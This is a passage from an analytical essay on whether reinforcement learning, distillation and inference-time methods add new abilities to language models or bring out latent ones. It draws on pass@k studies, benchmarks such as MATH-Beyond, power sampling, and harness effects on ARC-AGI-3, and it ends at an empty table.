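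### Information that pretraining did not contain

No elicitation method can draw out a fact that a model never learned, but training in tool-using environments can teach it one. This is the argument for treating such training as a source of added abilities. Suppose a company writes an internal software tool after a model's pretraining ends, and one of the tool's functions takes a date and an amount in an order that no public document mentions. A model that can run code might try one order, get an error message and try the other. If reinforcement learning then rewards the attempts that worked, the correct order can end up in the weights. A prompt could also supply this fact, but only by telling the model something new.

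Pass@k is a poor measure of latent ability in such cases. A base model that guesses the order of the two arguments is right half the time, so a test with a few attempts would count the ability as latent. If a task depends on ten arbitrary choices of this kind, the model gets them all right once in 1,024 attempts, the same rate as in the ten-step problem. But in the ten-step problem the model can do each step, though unreliably, whereas here it lacks the information and guesses. Picking the one correct attempt out of 1,024 takes 10 bits of information, which come from the checker. Success over many attempts can therefore make information that came from the environment look as if it had been in the model all along.

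DeepSeek's R1 work, the best-known public example of large-scale reinforcement learning, is not a strong example of later training adding new abilities. DeepSeek trained its R1-Zero model from a base model on problems with automatically checkable answers, without first fine-tuning it on worked solutions. Partway through, the model began to reconsider its own reasoning, and these "aha moments" initially looked like a new ability. Yuan and colleagues, who argue that reinforcement learning teaches new skills, acknowledge later findings that base models already showed this behavior. Krishnamurthy and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning made it more frequent by selecting a useful existing strategy. Checking answers to mathematics problems also gives a model much less outside information than letting it work with unfamiliar software.

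Laboratories' own accounts suggest that this stage of training has become more important. In an interview reported in The Decoder's *OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki says there is evidence that AI models*, Pachocki said that reinforcement learning matters even more for recent reasoning models than it did for earlier assistants. He added that these models are still "rooted in a model that has learned through pre-training", and he questioned whether the stages should count as separate. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Zvi Mowshowitz infers from OpenAI's nearly flat loss figures between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 that the company's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and the shift to reasoning models. If he is right, post-training could have produced that progress either by adding abilities or by bringing out a large number that the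 base models already had. Neither these figures nor the R1 work measures how much new information the models took from their training environments.

Defenders of the first view have no good reply when a model learns new facts from its environment during later training. They can say that the general skills of reading an error message and trying again came from pretraining, and that the new facts add little by comparison. That may often be true, but they would still be conceding that later training adds something and disputing only how much.

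Distillation brings in outside information more directly, and it works even on problems where all of the student's own attempts fail. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) gave their models a teacher's solutions to 20 carefully chosen problems before each of three rounds of reinforcement learning. The models could then solve more problems within 256 attempts than the base models. However, sixty solutions is very little teaching, so the students may already have had most of what they needed, as LIMA may have when thirty dialogues taught it to hold a conversation.

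Defenders of the first view reply that distillation only moves an ability from one model to another. They are right that the ability did not first arise in the student, but a student that can solve a problem within the budget only after distillation has still gained an ability from post-training. Whether the ability originally came from pretraining depends on how the teacher learned it. If the teacher got it from pretraining, that supports the first view, but if the teacher learned to complete long chains through reinforcement learning, post-training built the ability it passed on.

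## Whether reinforcement learning widens the set of problems a model can solve

If reinforcement learning gives a model new abilities, the trained model should solve problems that the base model fails even after many attempts. Researchers check this by sampling both models many times on the same problems and comparing their capability boundaries, the sets of problems each solves at least once. Yue and colleagues' comparison started most of the current debate. Their trained models did much better with one attempt, but the base models usually caught up and then overtook them within tens or hundreds of attempts.

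They covered three fields:

| Field | Starting models | Benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | LLaMA-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5 (7, 14 and 32 billion parameters), Qwen2.5-Math-7B | GSM8K, MATH500, Minerva, Olympiad, AIME24, AMC23 |
| Programming | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct-1M, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | LiveCodeBench, HumanEval+, MBPP+ |
| Problems with images | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | MathVista, MathVision |

Each starting model had a counterpart trained with RLVR, usually released by another group. In mathematics, RLVR began from the base model, but in the other two fields it began from models that had already had some post-training, so those results compare two stages of post-training. The largest k was 128 on most of the bigger mathematics benchmarks and 1,024 on AIME24 and AMC23, which have few problems. Both models got the same prompt, with no worked examples. This probably hurt the base models more,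 since without examples they often wrote badly formatted or nonsensical responses, and it makes the fact that they caught up more striking.

On Minerva, the 32-billion-parameter base model's solve rate within 128 attempts was about 9 percentage points higher than the trained model's. On AIME24, two strong trained models, Oat-Zero-7B and DAPO-32B, began with leads of up to nearly 30 points but eventually fell behind. Yue and colleagues also listed the problems each model solved. Qwen2.5-7B solved 23 of the 30 AIME24 problems before training and 19 afterward, all of them among the original 23. In one range of LiveCodeBench problems, the trained model solved 20, including 19 that the base model had also solved.

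They also measured the base model's perplexity on the trained model's solutions, which is lower when the base model assigns them higher probability. It was low, in the range of the responses the base model was most likely to write. This fits the idea that training made existing solutions more common, but the test used only two AIME24 problems with 16 responses from each model, so it adds little to the evidence from the lists of solved problems.

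### How the curves cross

Training can make a model twelve times as likely to solve a problem in one attempt, but less likely to solve it at least once in 256 attempts. For example, on a hypothetical benchmark of 100 problems, the base model has a 5% chance per attempt of solving each of 80 problems and never solves the other 20. The trained model can solve only 60 problems, but has an 80% chance per attempt on each of them.

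| Attempts per problem | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4% | 48% |
| 8 | 27% | 60% |
| 27 | 60% | 60% |
| 64 | 77% | 60% |
| 256 | 80% | 60% |

The trained model solves nearly all the problems it ever will within four attempts, while the base model keeps solving more long after that and overtakes it at about 27 attempts. The trained model is the better choice for someone who needs an answer on the first try, though someone with a reliable checker and a large computing budget might prefer the base model.

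The trained model may still be able to solve the 20 problems it seems to have lost. If it solves each of them once in a thousand attempts on average, it would solve about 4 or 5 of them within 256 attempts each and nearly all of them within 10,000. A lower score at 256 attempts therefore shows that some solutions became rarer, but not that training erased them.

### Why training tends to stay inside the boundary

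As described earlier, GRPO compares the attempts within a group, so a problem on which every attempt fails teaches the model nothing. Cai and colleagues work out how often a group is useful. If a model solves a problem with probability p per attempt, a group of G attempts contains at least one success and one failure with probability

1 − (1 − p)ᴳ − pᴳ

With groups of eight attempts, the chance that a group includes both successes and failures is 99% for a problem the model solves 50% of the time, 34% at a success rate of 5%, and 0.8% at 0.1%. Training therefore concentrates on problems of medium difficulty. Cai and colleagues also calculate that if a model fails a problem 256 times out of 256, its success rate is probably below 1.2%. A group of eight would then have at most a 9% chance of producing anything to learn from, and the chance could be far smaller.

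This explains why the boundary might not expand, but we need a second effect to explain why it would shrink. The same weights produce the answers to every problem, so when training favors one approach, the others become rarer on all problems. Suppose a model tries an unusual method in 10% of its attempts, and a particular problem can be solved only by that method, which works half the time. The model solves the problem in 5% of attempts. If training on other problems cuts the use of the method to 0.1%, the success rate falls to 0.05%, and the chance of a solution within 256 attempts drops from nearly 100% to 12%.

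Yue and colleagues tested whether this loss of variety explains the whole gap. They raised the trained model's sampling temperature, which makes its choices more random, until its output was about as varied as the base model's. The trained model then solved slightly more problems at large k, but still fewer than the base model. The loss of variety therefore explains only part of the gap. Adding randomness after training can't bring back a particular method that training has made rare.

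Yue and colleagues argue that starting from a pretrained model also limits the search for solutions. A program that learns Go from scratch has to explore, whereas a language model starts with strong tendencies from pretraining. Without them it would get almost no rewards, because random text almost never solves a mathematics problem. But they also make most of its attempts resemble solutions it can already write, and attempts that differ greatly from those usually fail because they are nonsense.

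The evidence that reinforcement learning shrinks the set of problems a model can solve is weaker than the evidence that it leaves the set unchanged. In a separate experiment, Yue and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 2,000 Omni-MATH problems with six algorithms (PPO, GRPO, Reinforce++, RLOO, ReMax and DAPO). With 256 attempts per problem, all six trained models solved slightly more of MATH500 than the base model did (96.4% to 97.4%, against 96.2%). On 821 unseen Omni-MATH problems, they solved between 67.0% and 69.7%, against 69.1% for the base model. These differences are too small to show much in either direction.

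A clearer decline appeared when they kept training with GRPO:

| Training steps | Omni-MATH test, 1 attempt | Omni-MATH test, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Between training steps 150 and 450, the model's score with one attempt per problem rose by about 3 points, while its score with 256 attempts fell by more than 4. Its one-attempt score on the training problems meanwhile rose by 16 points, which suggests that much of the later improvement was limited to problems it had already seen. Sampling 32 attempts per problem during training instead of 8 improved the score at 128 attempts, though the base model still scored higher. Adding a penalty for moving too far from the base model made that score much worse, even though one might expect the penalty to preserve variety.

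### When a right answer is a guess

One objection is that pass@k in mathematics gives credit for lucky answers. As calculated earlier, blind guessing would get most AIME questions right within 1,024 attempts, and a base model's guesses are better than blind. If the base model catches up at large k by guessing, the crossing is weak evidence about reasoning.

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, tested this with one of the model pairs that Yue and colleagues had used, Qwen2.5-32B and DAPO-Qwen-32B. They proposed a stricter score, CoT-Pass@K, which counts a problem as solved only if at least one attempt has both a correct answer and sound reasoning. There were too many solutions to read by hand, so they used another language model, DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, to judge each one several times.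 They reported results under three rules for accepting a solution, which required at least one favorable verdict, a majority, or all of them.

With ordinary pass@k, Wen and colleagues saw the same crossing as Yue and colleagues. With the stricter score, the trained model stayed clearly ahead on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 at every k up to 1,024. The gap was larger on AIME 2025, which came out after the base model's training data ended, so the base model could not have memorized its answers. Training made little difference on MATH-500 and AMC23, where the base model could reason its way to most answers given enough attempts. It made no difference on Minerva, and Wen and colleagues suggest that Minerva's physics problems and free-form answers were too unlike the training problems, which all had whole-number answers.

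Training that rewards only the final answer can improve the reasoning too. Wen and colleagues prove this under one main assumption, that sound reasoning leads to the right answer more often than flawed reasoning does. Suppose a model reasons soundly in 10% of its attempts, and that sound reasoning gives the right answer 90% of the time and flawed reasoning 5% of the time. The average reward is then 0.135, and in a large group GRPO gives the sound attempts an average weight of +2.24 and the flawed ones −0.25. Training therefore makes sound attempts more common, even though nobody checks the reasoning.

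However, the process can stop too early. When Wen and colleagues repeated the DAPO training, the model came to answer most of the training questions correctly nearly every time. For those questions, the median share of correct answers with sound reasoning was only about 70%. When every attempt at a question is correct, all of them get the same reward, so the training can't fix the flawed reasoning that remains.

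The weak point of this study is the judge, an 8-billion-parameter model, which Wen and colleagues acknowledge as a key limitation. They checked by hand some cases where the base model had a few right answers but no approved reasoning, and they also found the errors serious. However, a 2025 version of the paper defined correct reasoning as both accurate and complete, so a valid solution could fail for skipping steps, and a base model may skip steps that a trained model writes out. Wen and colleagues also listed the small number of trained models they tested as a limitation.

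Hand checks by Yue and colleagues, however, suggest that not all of the base model's late successes are guesses, though the numbers are tiny. They first removed 12 of the 30 AIME24 problems because Qwen2.5-7B could sometimes guess the answers without writing any reasoning. Among the hardest remaining problems that it solved, the base model had a sound solution for 5 of the 6 the researchers could clearly grade. The trained model had one for 4 of 6.

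Programming avoids most of this dispute, because a program has to pass a set of tests and a lucky guess almost never does. Yue and colleagues found the same crossing in programming, including for DeepCoder-14B, which another group had trained from a distilled model. But when Wen and colleagues compared AceReason-Nemotron-7B with the distilled model it came from, the trained model stayed ahead on most of the six LiveCodeBench versions, with up to 1,024 attempts. Skywork-OR1, trained from the same distilled model, also kept a lead on the latest version, and with many attempts that lead came entirely from the medium and hard problems. The training recipe and the difficulty of the problems probably matter more than guessing, which can't explain why training widens the set of programming problems that some models can solve but not others.

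### A benchmark that leaves room for improvement

An easy benchmark may not show that training has widened the set of problems a model can solve. Qwen2.5-7B could already solve all but 19 of the 500 MATH500 problems within 256 attempts, so the benchmark could show almost no gain from later training. Mayilvahanan, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues (2025) built the *MATH-Beyond* benchmark to correct this, using problems that small open models fail even with 1,024 attempts.

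The researchers started with 53,682 competition problems and kept those with whole-number answers that didn't depend on a figure. They removed any problem that a distilled 7-billion-parameter model solved within 16 attempts, and took a random sample of the rest. To check the listed answers, they kept a problem only if o4-mini-high or GPT-5-Mini, two much stronger OpenAI models, reached the same answer within two tries. After they removed duplicates of standard tests, 184 problems remained. On 181 of these, at least one of the 21 or so models in their suite failed all 1,024 attempts, and on 41, all 11 of the models they classed as base models did.

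Automatic checkers can also make a model look weaker than it is. For example, Mayilvahanan and colleagues found that some checkers failed a model that wrote 20 and then corrected itself to 25, because they read only the first marked answer. The researchers designed their own checker to avoid such errors. The remaining problems are not especially hard for people. GPT-5 rated their difficulty at a median of 4 out of 10, and rated none of the 41 hardest for the models above 6.5.

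Because the starting model has failed every problem in its set, any problem that the trained model solves counts as an expansion:

| Starting model | Later training | Problems the starting model failed | Solved afterward |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill 1.5B | DeepScaleR (reinforcement learning) | 115 | 6 (5%) |
| R1-Distill 1.5B | Nemotron v1 (reinforcement learning) | 115 | 9 (8%) |
| R1-Distill 1.5B | Nemotron v2 (reinforcement learning) | 115 | 11 (10%) |
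| R1-Distill 7B | Skywork-OR1 (reinforcement learning) | 99 | 21 (21%) |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | Qwen3-4B (distillation) | 112 | 66 (59%) |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | Qwen3-8B (distillation) | 116 | 77 (66%) |

The small gains may overstate what reinforcement learning added. A model that fails a problem 1,024 times can still solve it with more tries. If the starting model's true success rate on each of its 115 problems were one in 10,000, it would solve about 10% of them in a fresh batch of 1,024 attempts without any training. That matches the best result among the three 1.5-billion-parameter models. However, Mayilvahanan and colleagues report that the trained models' gains largely level off as k approaches 1,024, whereas lucky successes at a constant low rate would keep accumulating. They recommend that anyone using the benchmark first rerun the starting models on the same problems, which would show how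 much of the gain is luck.

Skywork-OR1's higher figure fits the lost-variety explanation above, since its developers trained it at a higher sampling temperature and adjusted the training to keep its output varied. Mayilvahanan and colleagues take this result as a sign that more exploration helps, but the evidence is weak because it comes from a single model that also started from a larger base model.

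### Longer and staged training

Perhaps the training in these studies was too short or too narrow. NVIDIA's ProRL (2025), short for prolonged reinforcement learning, is the best-known attempt to show this, and claims that longer training expands the set of problems a model can solve. According to Wen and colleagues' summary, the NVIDIA researchers suspected that earlier experiments had stayed within a single field, such as mathematics, and had stopped before the model really began to explore. They found new patterns of reasoning after longer training, but acknowledged that some of the model's capacity, measured by pass@k, had fallen.

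The two Nemotron models in the table above come from this project. They solved 9 and 11 of the 115 problems, a difference that Mayilvahanan and colleagues attribute to longer training. This is a small gain if the aim is to solve new competition problems. But it doesn't refute ProRL, since both versions started from a model that had already learned from DeepSeek-R1's solutions, and the benchmark contains only mathematics. Longer training could help more in fields where the starting model had little practice.

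The effect of longer training probably depends on what the model practices. In the experiment by Yue and colleagues, continued training on the same 2,000 problems lowered the score at 256 attempts. As the model masters the easy problems and keeps failing the hardest ones, both groups stop providing a training signal, so the model learns less from each additional step.

The curriculum method of Cai and colleagues (2026) tries to fix this by moving the training toward problems at the edge of what the model can do. Each of its three rounds has the same steps:

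1. The researchers sample every training problem 256 times, with three different random seeds, and sort the problems by how many attempts the model needs for its first success.
2. A stronger model writes solutions to a few problems that the model barely solves or just fails to solve, and the researchers fine-tune the model on them.
3. They run ordinary GRPO on a range of problems that is as hard as possible while still producing some successes.

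They then sample the problems again, since the set the model can solve may have changed. In one case, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct initially couldn't solve 113 training problems within 256 attempts. After three rounds it could solve 77 of these, but it could no longer solve 9 others.

Cai and colleagues tested five models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and MATH500. On average, the curriculum raised the score at 256 attempts by 9.8 points over the starting models, while ordinary RLVR lowered it by 0.5. The difference was largest for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on MATH500, where the starting model scored 73.6%, compared with 55.4% after ordinary RLVR and 88.0% after training with the curriculum instead.

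The effect of ordinary RLVR varied widely between models, which the average doesn't show. It lowered Llama's score on all three benchmarks but raised Qwen3-8B's on all three, including a 24-point gain on AIME 2025. On two of the benchmarks, Qwen3-8B did better with ordinary RLVR than with the curriculum. An AIME test has only 30 questions, but a 24-point gain is still about seven of them. These results make it hard to argue that RLVR never widens the set of problems a model can solve.

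However, the curriculum doesn't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, because each round also includes solutions from a teacher. The basic recipe uses 20 per round, and some models got as many as 43, for a total of 60 to 103. Cai and colleagues compare the full method with the starting model and with ordinary RLVR. Neither comparison separates the effect of the teacher's solutions from the effect of better-chosen practice.

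Some of the starting scores also look too low. DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, the model that Wen and colleagues used to judge mathematical reasoning, solved only 15.2% of MATH500 problems with one attempt and 78.2% with 256. The older Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct solved 49.8% and 95.4%. The test setup probably held the reasoning model back, perhaps through a short limit on response length. If that limit was the cause, part of the improvement could come from learning to finish within it, which would be elicitation. The paper's tables also give different values for some one-attempt scores, so the results at 256 attempts are safer to use.

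### How distillation differs

Distillation expanded the set of problems models could solve more consistently than reinforcement learning did in both studies that measured it. Yue and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-Math-7B with two versions of it, one distilled from DeepSeek-R1 and one trained with RLVR. As usual, the RLVR version led at small k, but the base model caught up as k grew. The distilled version stayed well above the base model at every k. In MATH-Beyond, distilled models solved 59% to 66% of the problems that their base models had failed, compared with 5% to 21% for models trained with reinforcement learning.

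Fine-tuning on a teacher's solution doesn't require the student to find the solution by chance first, because it raises the probability of every step right away, however unlikely the student was to write it.

The size of the difference is harder to estimate because these comparisons are not evenly matched, as Mayilvahanan and colleagues acknowledge. The distilled models they tested started from ordinary base models, while the models trained with reinforcement learning started from models that had already been distilled and may have had less left to gain. A distilled model also learns from full solutions, which contain far more information than a reward of 1 or 0. A fair test would use the same base model, problems and amount of computing power for both methods.

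Wen and colleagues ran an experiment that comes closer to this. They had DAPO-Qwen-32B, the model trained with reinforcement learning, write solutions to its training problems, and then fine-tuned the original Qwen2.5-32B on them. The fine-tuned model nearly matched DAPO-Qwen-32B on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025, with one attempt and with many. Fine-tuning on the base model's own correct solutions helped much less. Solutions from later in the reinforcement learning run, even those in which the judge had found errors, also made better training material than early ones.

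So reinforcement learning had produced solutions worth copying that the base model could not easily have produced itself. This weakens the sharp contrast that Yue and colleagues draw between reinforcement learning and distillation. Much of distillation's advantage comes from having a better teacher, and reinforcement learning may have helped make the teacher better. DeepSeek-R1, the teacher in their comparison, is a much larger model that DeepSeek trained with reinforcement learning.

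### From small models to frontier systems

Nearly all of this evidence comes from open models with 1.5 billion to 32 billion parameters, mostly from the Qwen family and mostly tested on competition mathematics. Wen and colleagues note that most studies of RLVR stop at 32 billion because the training is so expensive. For models of this size, there is good reason to believe that standard RLVR mainly makes existing solutions more reliable, but there are credible exceptions, especially on difficult programming problems and in mathematics when researchers check the reasoning. Whether RLVR shrinks the set of problems a model can solve depends on the model, the length of training and the number of attempts.

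The point about missing rewards should carry over best to frontier systems, because it rests on arithmetic. If success or failure is the only signal, a model of any size learns nothing from a group of attempts that all fail. But a stronger base model has fewer such groups. Suppose better pretraining raises the success rate on a hard problem from 0.1% to 5%. The share of eight-attempt groups that the model can learn from then rises from 0.8% to 34%. Reinforcement learning can therefore work on much harder problems in a larger model, and mastering those may bring still harder ones within reach. The fact that a small model gets stuck early is therefore weak evidence about how far this process can go.

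Frontier developers can also train for longer and on more varied tasks than the academic groups did. Yue and colleagues suggest that larger-scale training, better exploration and repeated interaction with an environment might overcome the limits they found. In their experiments, the model gave one response per attempt and was graded at the end. A model that can test its work and try again may reach solutions that it would almost never write in a single response.

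MATH-Beyond illustrates that a small model's boundary is a poor guide to a larger model's. For every problem in the set, at least one small model failed 1,024 times in a row, yet o4-mini-high or GPT-5-Mini solved it within two attempts. Mayilvahanan and colleagues selected the problems to meet both conditions, so the results aren't a fair measure of how good the stronger models are. They also can't show whether the stronger models' ability came from pretraining, reinforcement learning or distillation. Finding that out with pass@k would require sampling a frontier system and its base model, and usually only the developer has access to both.

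## What longer reasoning, repeated attempts and better tools bring out of a fixed model

More inference-time compute or better software doesn't change a model's weights, so further training can't explain any additional problems the model solves. Inference-time methods are therefore a direct way to look for latent abilities, as long as they don't supply the answer from outside.

### Ways to use more computation

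The simplest method is to let the model reason for longer before it answers. Mirtaheri, Edelman and colleagues (2025), in *Let Me Think!*, call this sequential scaling and list several ways to lengthen the chain of thought. A prompt can ask for step-by-step reasoning, or the software can put "Wait" in place of the end-of-text token so that the model continues. Worked examples in the prompt can also help. In tests reported in *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), longer worked examples generally raised base models' scores on MATH-500. On harder problems, however, the examples could keep the reasoning too short, so the researchers left them out.

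How much a model gains from longer reasoning depends on its earlier training. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, notes in an essay on reasoning models that the original GPT-4 improved little when people asked it to think longer. Long reasoning became much more useful after laboratories began using reinforcement learning to reward correct answers.

Another method is to collect many independent attempts and take the most common answer. This majority vote needs no checker, but it works only if the right answer is the most common one. If a model gets a problem right in 40% of its attempts and its mistakes are all different, a vote over 50 attempts will almost certainly be correct. But if the right answer appears in 10% of attempts and one particular mistake appears in 30%, the vote will nearly always produce that mistake.

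A checker can do better. In best-of-n sampling, the model writes n attempts, and a set of tests, a proof checker or a second model picks the best one. Search applies the same idea to unfinished solutions. The software prompts the model for several possible next steps, scores them, keeps the most promising and repeats. An early mistake then wastes one step instead of a whole attempt, which is how the step-by-step checker described earlier cut the number of tries needed from a million to forty. Unfinished reasoning is hard to score well, though. Epoch AI notes that Monte Carlo tree search, a method used in Go programs, had brought only modest gains in language models' reasoning before reinforcement learning became the dominant approach.

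Finally, a harness can give the model tools and a memory, so that it can run code, keep notes and build on earlier work over many steps. A harness can also supply information that the model lacks. If it includes a finished maze solver, for example, success at mazes is little evidence of the model's own ability.

### Having the right answer and recognizing it

Pass@k measures only coverage, meaning whether at least one of the k attempts is right. A person or an automated method still has to select the right answer. In the example with the tempting mistake, 50 attempts include the right answer 99.5% of the time, but a majority vote almost never selects it.

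Picking out a correct answer from many attempts gets harder as correct answers get rarer, so a checker that works well on easy problems can be nearly useless on hard ones. Suppose a model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts, and a checker accepts every correct solution but also 1% of the wrong ones. Out of 1,000 attempts, the checker will accept about one correct solution and ten wrong ones, so a solution picked at random from those it accepts has about a 9% chance of being right.

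Fowler, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *The Capability Frontier*, estimated how well existing models could do if choosing among models and their answers were perfect and free. They gave 21 models ten attempts each at the questions in 16 benchmarks, which covered programming, reasoning, medicine and other subjects. They then compared the results with the best single model on each benchmark. Choosing the most suitable model for each question cut the error rate by an average of 54%. Using all ten attempts from every model, with a judge that always recognized a correct answer, cut it by 82%.

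Picking the model with the best record makes that model look better than it is, because its record is partly luck. If 21 models each have an even chance of answering a question correctly, the luckiest will get about 8 of its 10 attempts right. Fowler and colleagues estimate that this effect would have inflated accuracy by 1.2% on average, and they removed it from the 54% figure.

The claim in their subtitle that benchmarks miss 82% of model performance is easy to misread. The 82% is the average of the percentage reductions in errors on each benchmark, so a benchmark on which the best model made few errors counts as much as a hard one. On one set of Python problems, for example, a rise from 97.4% to 100% counts as a 100% reduction. The average score rose from 82.4% to 95.2%, which is a 73% reduction in errors.

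Some of these gains also reflect guessing. The score on GPQA Diamond, a set of multiple-choice science questions, rose from 94% to 100%, but with four options per question, ten blind guesses would include the right answer 94% of the time. The harder programming benchmarks are more informative because a lucky guess rarely passes the tests. The score rose from 35.8% to 77.5% on BigCodeBench and from 40.8% to 74.2% on Terminal-Bench 2.0, which consists of command-line tasks.

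Even these results don't measure the latent ability of any one model, since they combine up to 210 attempts from 21 models. Fowler and colleagues' summary describes a comparison at matched cost, but their tables show that the combined attempts cost an average of $9.34 per question, compared with $0.17 for the best single model.

### Reasoning with Sampling

A model's own probabilities can also guide selection. Karan and Du (2025) asked in *Reasoning with Sampling* whether a base model could match RLVR without further training or a checker. They reasoned that if RLVR mainly sharpens the base model's distribution, one should be able to sample from a sharpened distribution directly.

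Sharpening raises the probability of each complete response to a power α and rescales the results to sum to 1. With α = 4, the value that worked best, a response that was twice as likely as another becomes 16 times as likely. Low-temperature sampling, a common setting that makes a model's choices less random, is similar but sharpens the choice of each token separately.

In an example adapted from Karan and Du, a response can start with token A, which leads to one solution with a total probability of 40%, or with token B, which leads to three solutions with a probability of 20% each. Low-temperature sampling weights A by 0.4⁴ and B by 0.6⁴, so it starts with B 84% of the time. The power distribution weights A by 0.4⁴ and B by 3 × 0.2⁴, so it starts with A 84% of the time. It favors openings that lead to one likely solution over those that lead to several less likely ones. Karan and Du argue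 that this helps with reasoning, where a token that seems likely can commit the model to a bad path.

Nobody can calculate this distribution exactly, because that would mean adding up the probabilities of all possible responses. Karan and Du approximate it with a standard statistical technique called Metropolis-Hastings:

1. The model writes a block of 192 tokens.
2. The software picks a random position in the text so far, and the model rewrites everything after it.
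3. The software compares the two versions and decides at random whether to keep the new one, with odds that favor the version the base model considers more likely.
4. After ten rewrites, the model adds another block and the process repeats.

They compared the results with those of GRPO, which they ran on the training problems from MATH:

| Model and benchmark | Ordinary sampling | Low temperature | Power sampling | After GRPO |
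|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MATH500 | 49.6% | 69.0% | 74.8% | 78.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MATH500 | 49.8% | 62.8% | 70.6% | 74.0% |
| Phi-3.5-mini, MATH500 | 40.0% | 47.8% | 50.8% | 40.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, HumanEval | 32.9% | 51.2% | 57.3% | 53.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, HumanEval | 32.9% | 52.4% | 62.2% | 56.1% |
| Phi-3.5-mini, HumanEval | 21.3% | 58.5% | 73.2% | 13.4% |

For the two Qwen models on MATH500, power sampling achieved about 86% of the improvement that GRPO training did. Lowering only the temperature, which anyone can do, achieved 67% of GRPO's improvement for one model and 54% for the other.

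The programming results look even better for power sampling, but the comparison is less fair. Karan and Du trained the GRPO models only on mathematics, and training on programming problems would probably have helped them more on HumanEval. Power sampling's largest lead over GRPO is nearly 60 points, for Phi-3.5-mini. Power sampling raised that model's score by 52 points, while the mathematics training lowered it by about 8. The model had also been instruction-tuned beforehand, so it wasn't a base model. The two Qwen models have identical scores with ordinary sampling on both HumanEval and GPQA, which would be a strange coincidence and may be an error in the table.

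Power sampling also kept the variety that GRPO lost. When Qwen2.5-Math-7B got several attempts at each MATH500 problem, it solved more with power sampling than after GRPO, and with many attempts it solved as many as the base model did with ordinary sampling. A model can therefore do much better on its first attempt without losing coverage, so sharpening does not have to cause the losses some researchers see after RLVR.

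These gains required about 8.8 times as many tokens as ordinary sampling, for responses that averaged 679 tokens. With the same settings, the multiplier grows in proportion to response length, so it would be about 130 at 10,000 tokens. Researchers have since worked on variants that need less compute, such as the one in *Sample Where You Struggle* (2026), which uses the model's uncertainty to guide sampling.

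Karan and Du provide good evidence that most of the gain from this GRPO training on MATH500 was already latent in the model, and could be brought out without the training by using roughly nine times the usual number of tokens. They tested only small models on fairly short problems, so their results are much weaker evidence about the long training runs behind frontier systems.

### One model, two harnesses

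Changing the harness can matter as much as changing how a model samples. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of small turn-based games without instructions, and its scores depend on how many actions a model needs compared with people. ARC Prize, the organization behind the benchmark, reports in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, scored 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another.

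With the Standard harness, Astra could carry forward only the notes it wrote for itself. The Provider Adapter harness also preserved its hidden reasoning between turns and used compaction, which shortens a long conversation while trying to keep what matters. ARC Prize tested both at six levels of reasoning effort:

| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Approximate cost, Standard | Approximate cost, Provider Adapter |
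|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

Astra scored 34 points higher on the second harness with its reasoning effort set to none than it did on the first at maximum effort. It also used 49% fewer tokens with the Provider Adapter on the combinations of game and effort level that it solved with both harnesses.

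OpenAI had found the likely reason two months earlier with an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so Sol had to work out the game again each turn. It also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and turned on compaction, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it used about a sixth as many output tokens. OpenAI trains its models with access to their earlier reasoning, so the official harness had removed information they relied on.

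Neither harness includes an explanation of how the games work, so the extra points reflect what Astra could do when it had access to its own earlier reasoning. The Standard harness is still useful for comparing different companies' models under the same conditions. Many news reports compare Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, but as TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out, those scores come from different harnesses. The gap between them therefore combines the effects of a newer model and a better harness. On the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7%, eight times Sol's 7.8%, while a better harness tripled Sol's score.

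ARC Prize also tried a third harness, PRO-LONG, in which Astra could run its own code. For a maze game with guards, Astra wrote a program to find paths, then added others to handle combat and predict the guards' patrols. ARC Prize treats these results as the combined performance of the model and its tools. That is reasonable for a comparison with people who had no computer, but Astra wrote the game-specific tools itself, so the model still accounts for much of the performance.

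### Open problems with a price limit

In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom gave five models 68 conjectures associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős, all open in August 2026. The models had to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a programming language that lets software check every step of a proof. Each model got one attempt per problem, with limits of $300 and 72 hours. Astra solved 2 of the 68, and the other four models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5.1, solved none.

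Astra solved a third problem in that run, at a cost of $405. OpenAI had not yet published Astra's prices, so the harness used Sol's lower ones and let attempts run to between $545 and $572. Adamczewski and Bloom later corrected the costs and excluded the third solution only because it exceeded the benchmark's price limit.

They also made less systematic attempts with larger, though still limited, budgets and some changes to the agent's setup. Across all attempts, Astra solved five problems:

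| Problem | Successful attempts | Cost of each solution |
|---|---|---|
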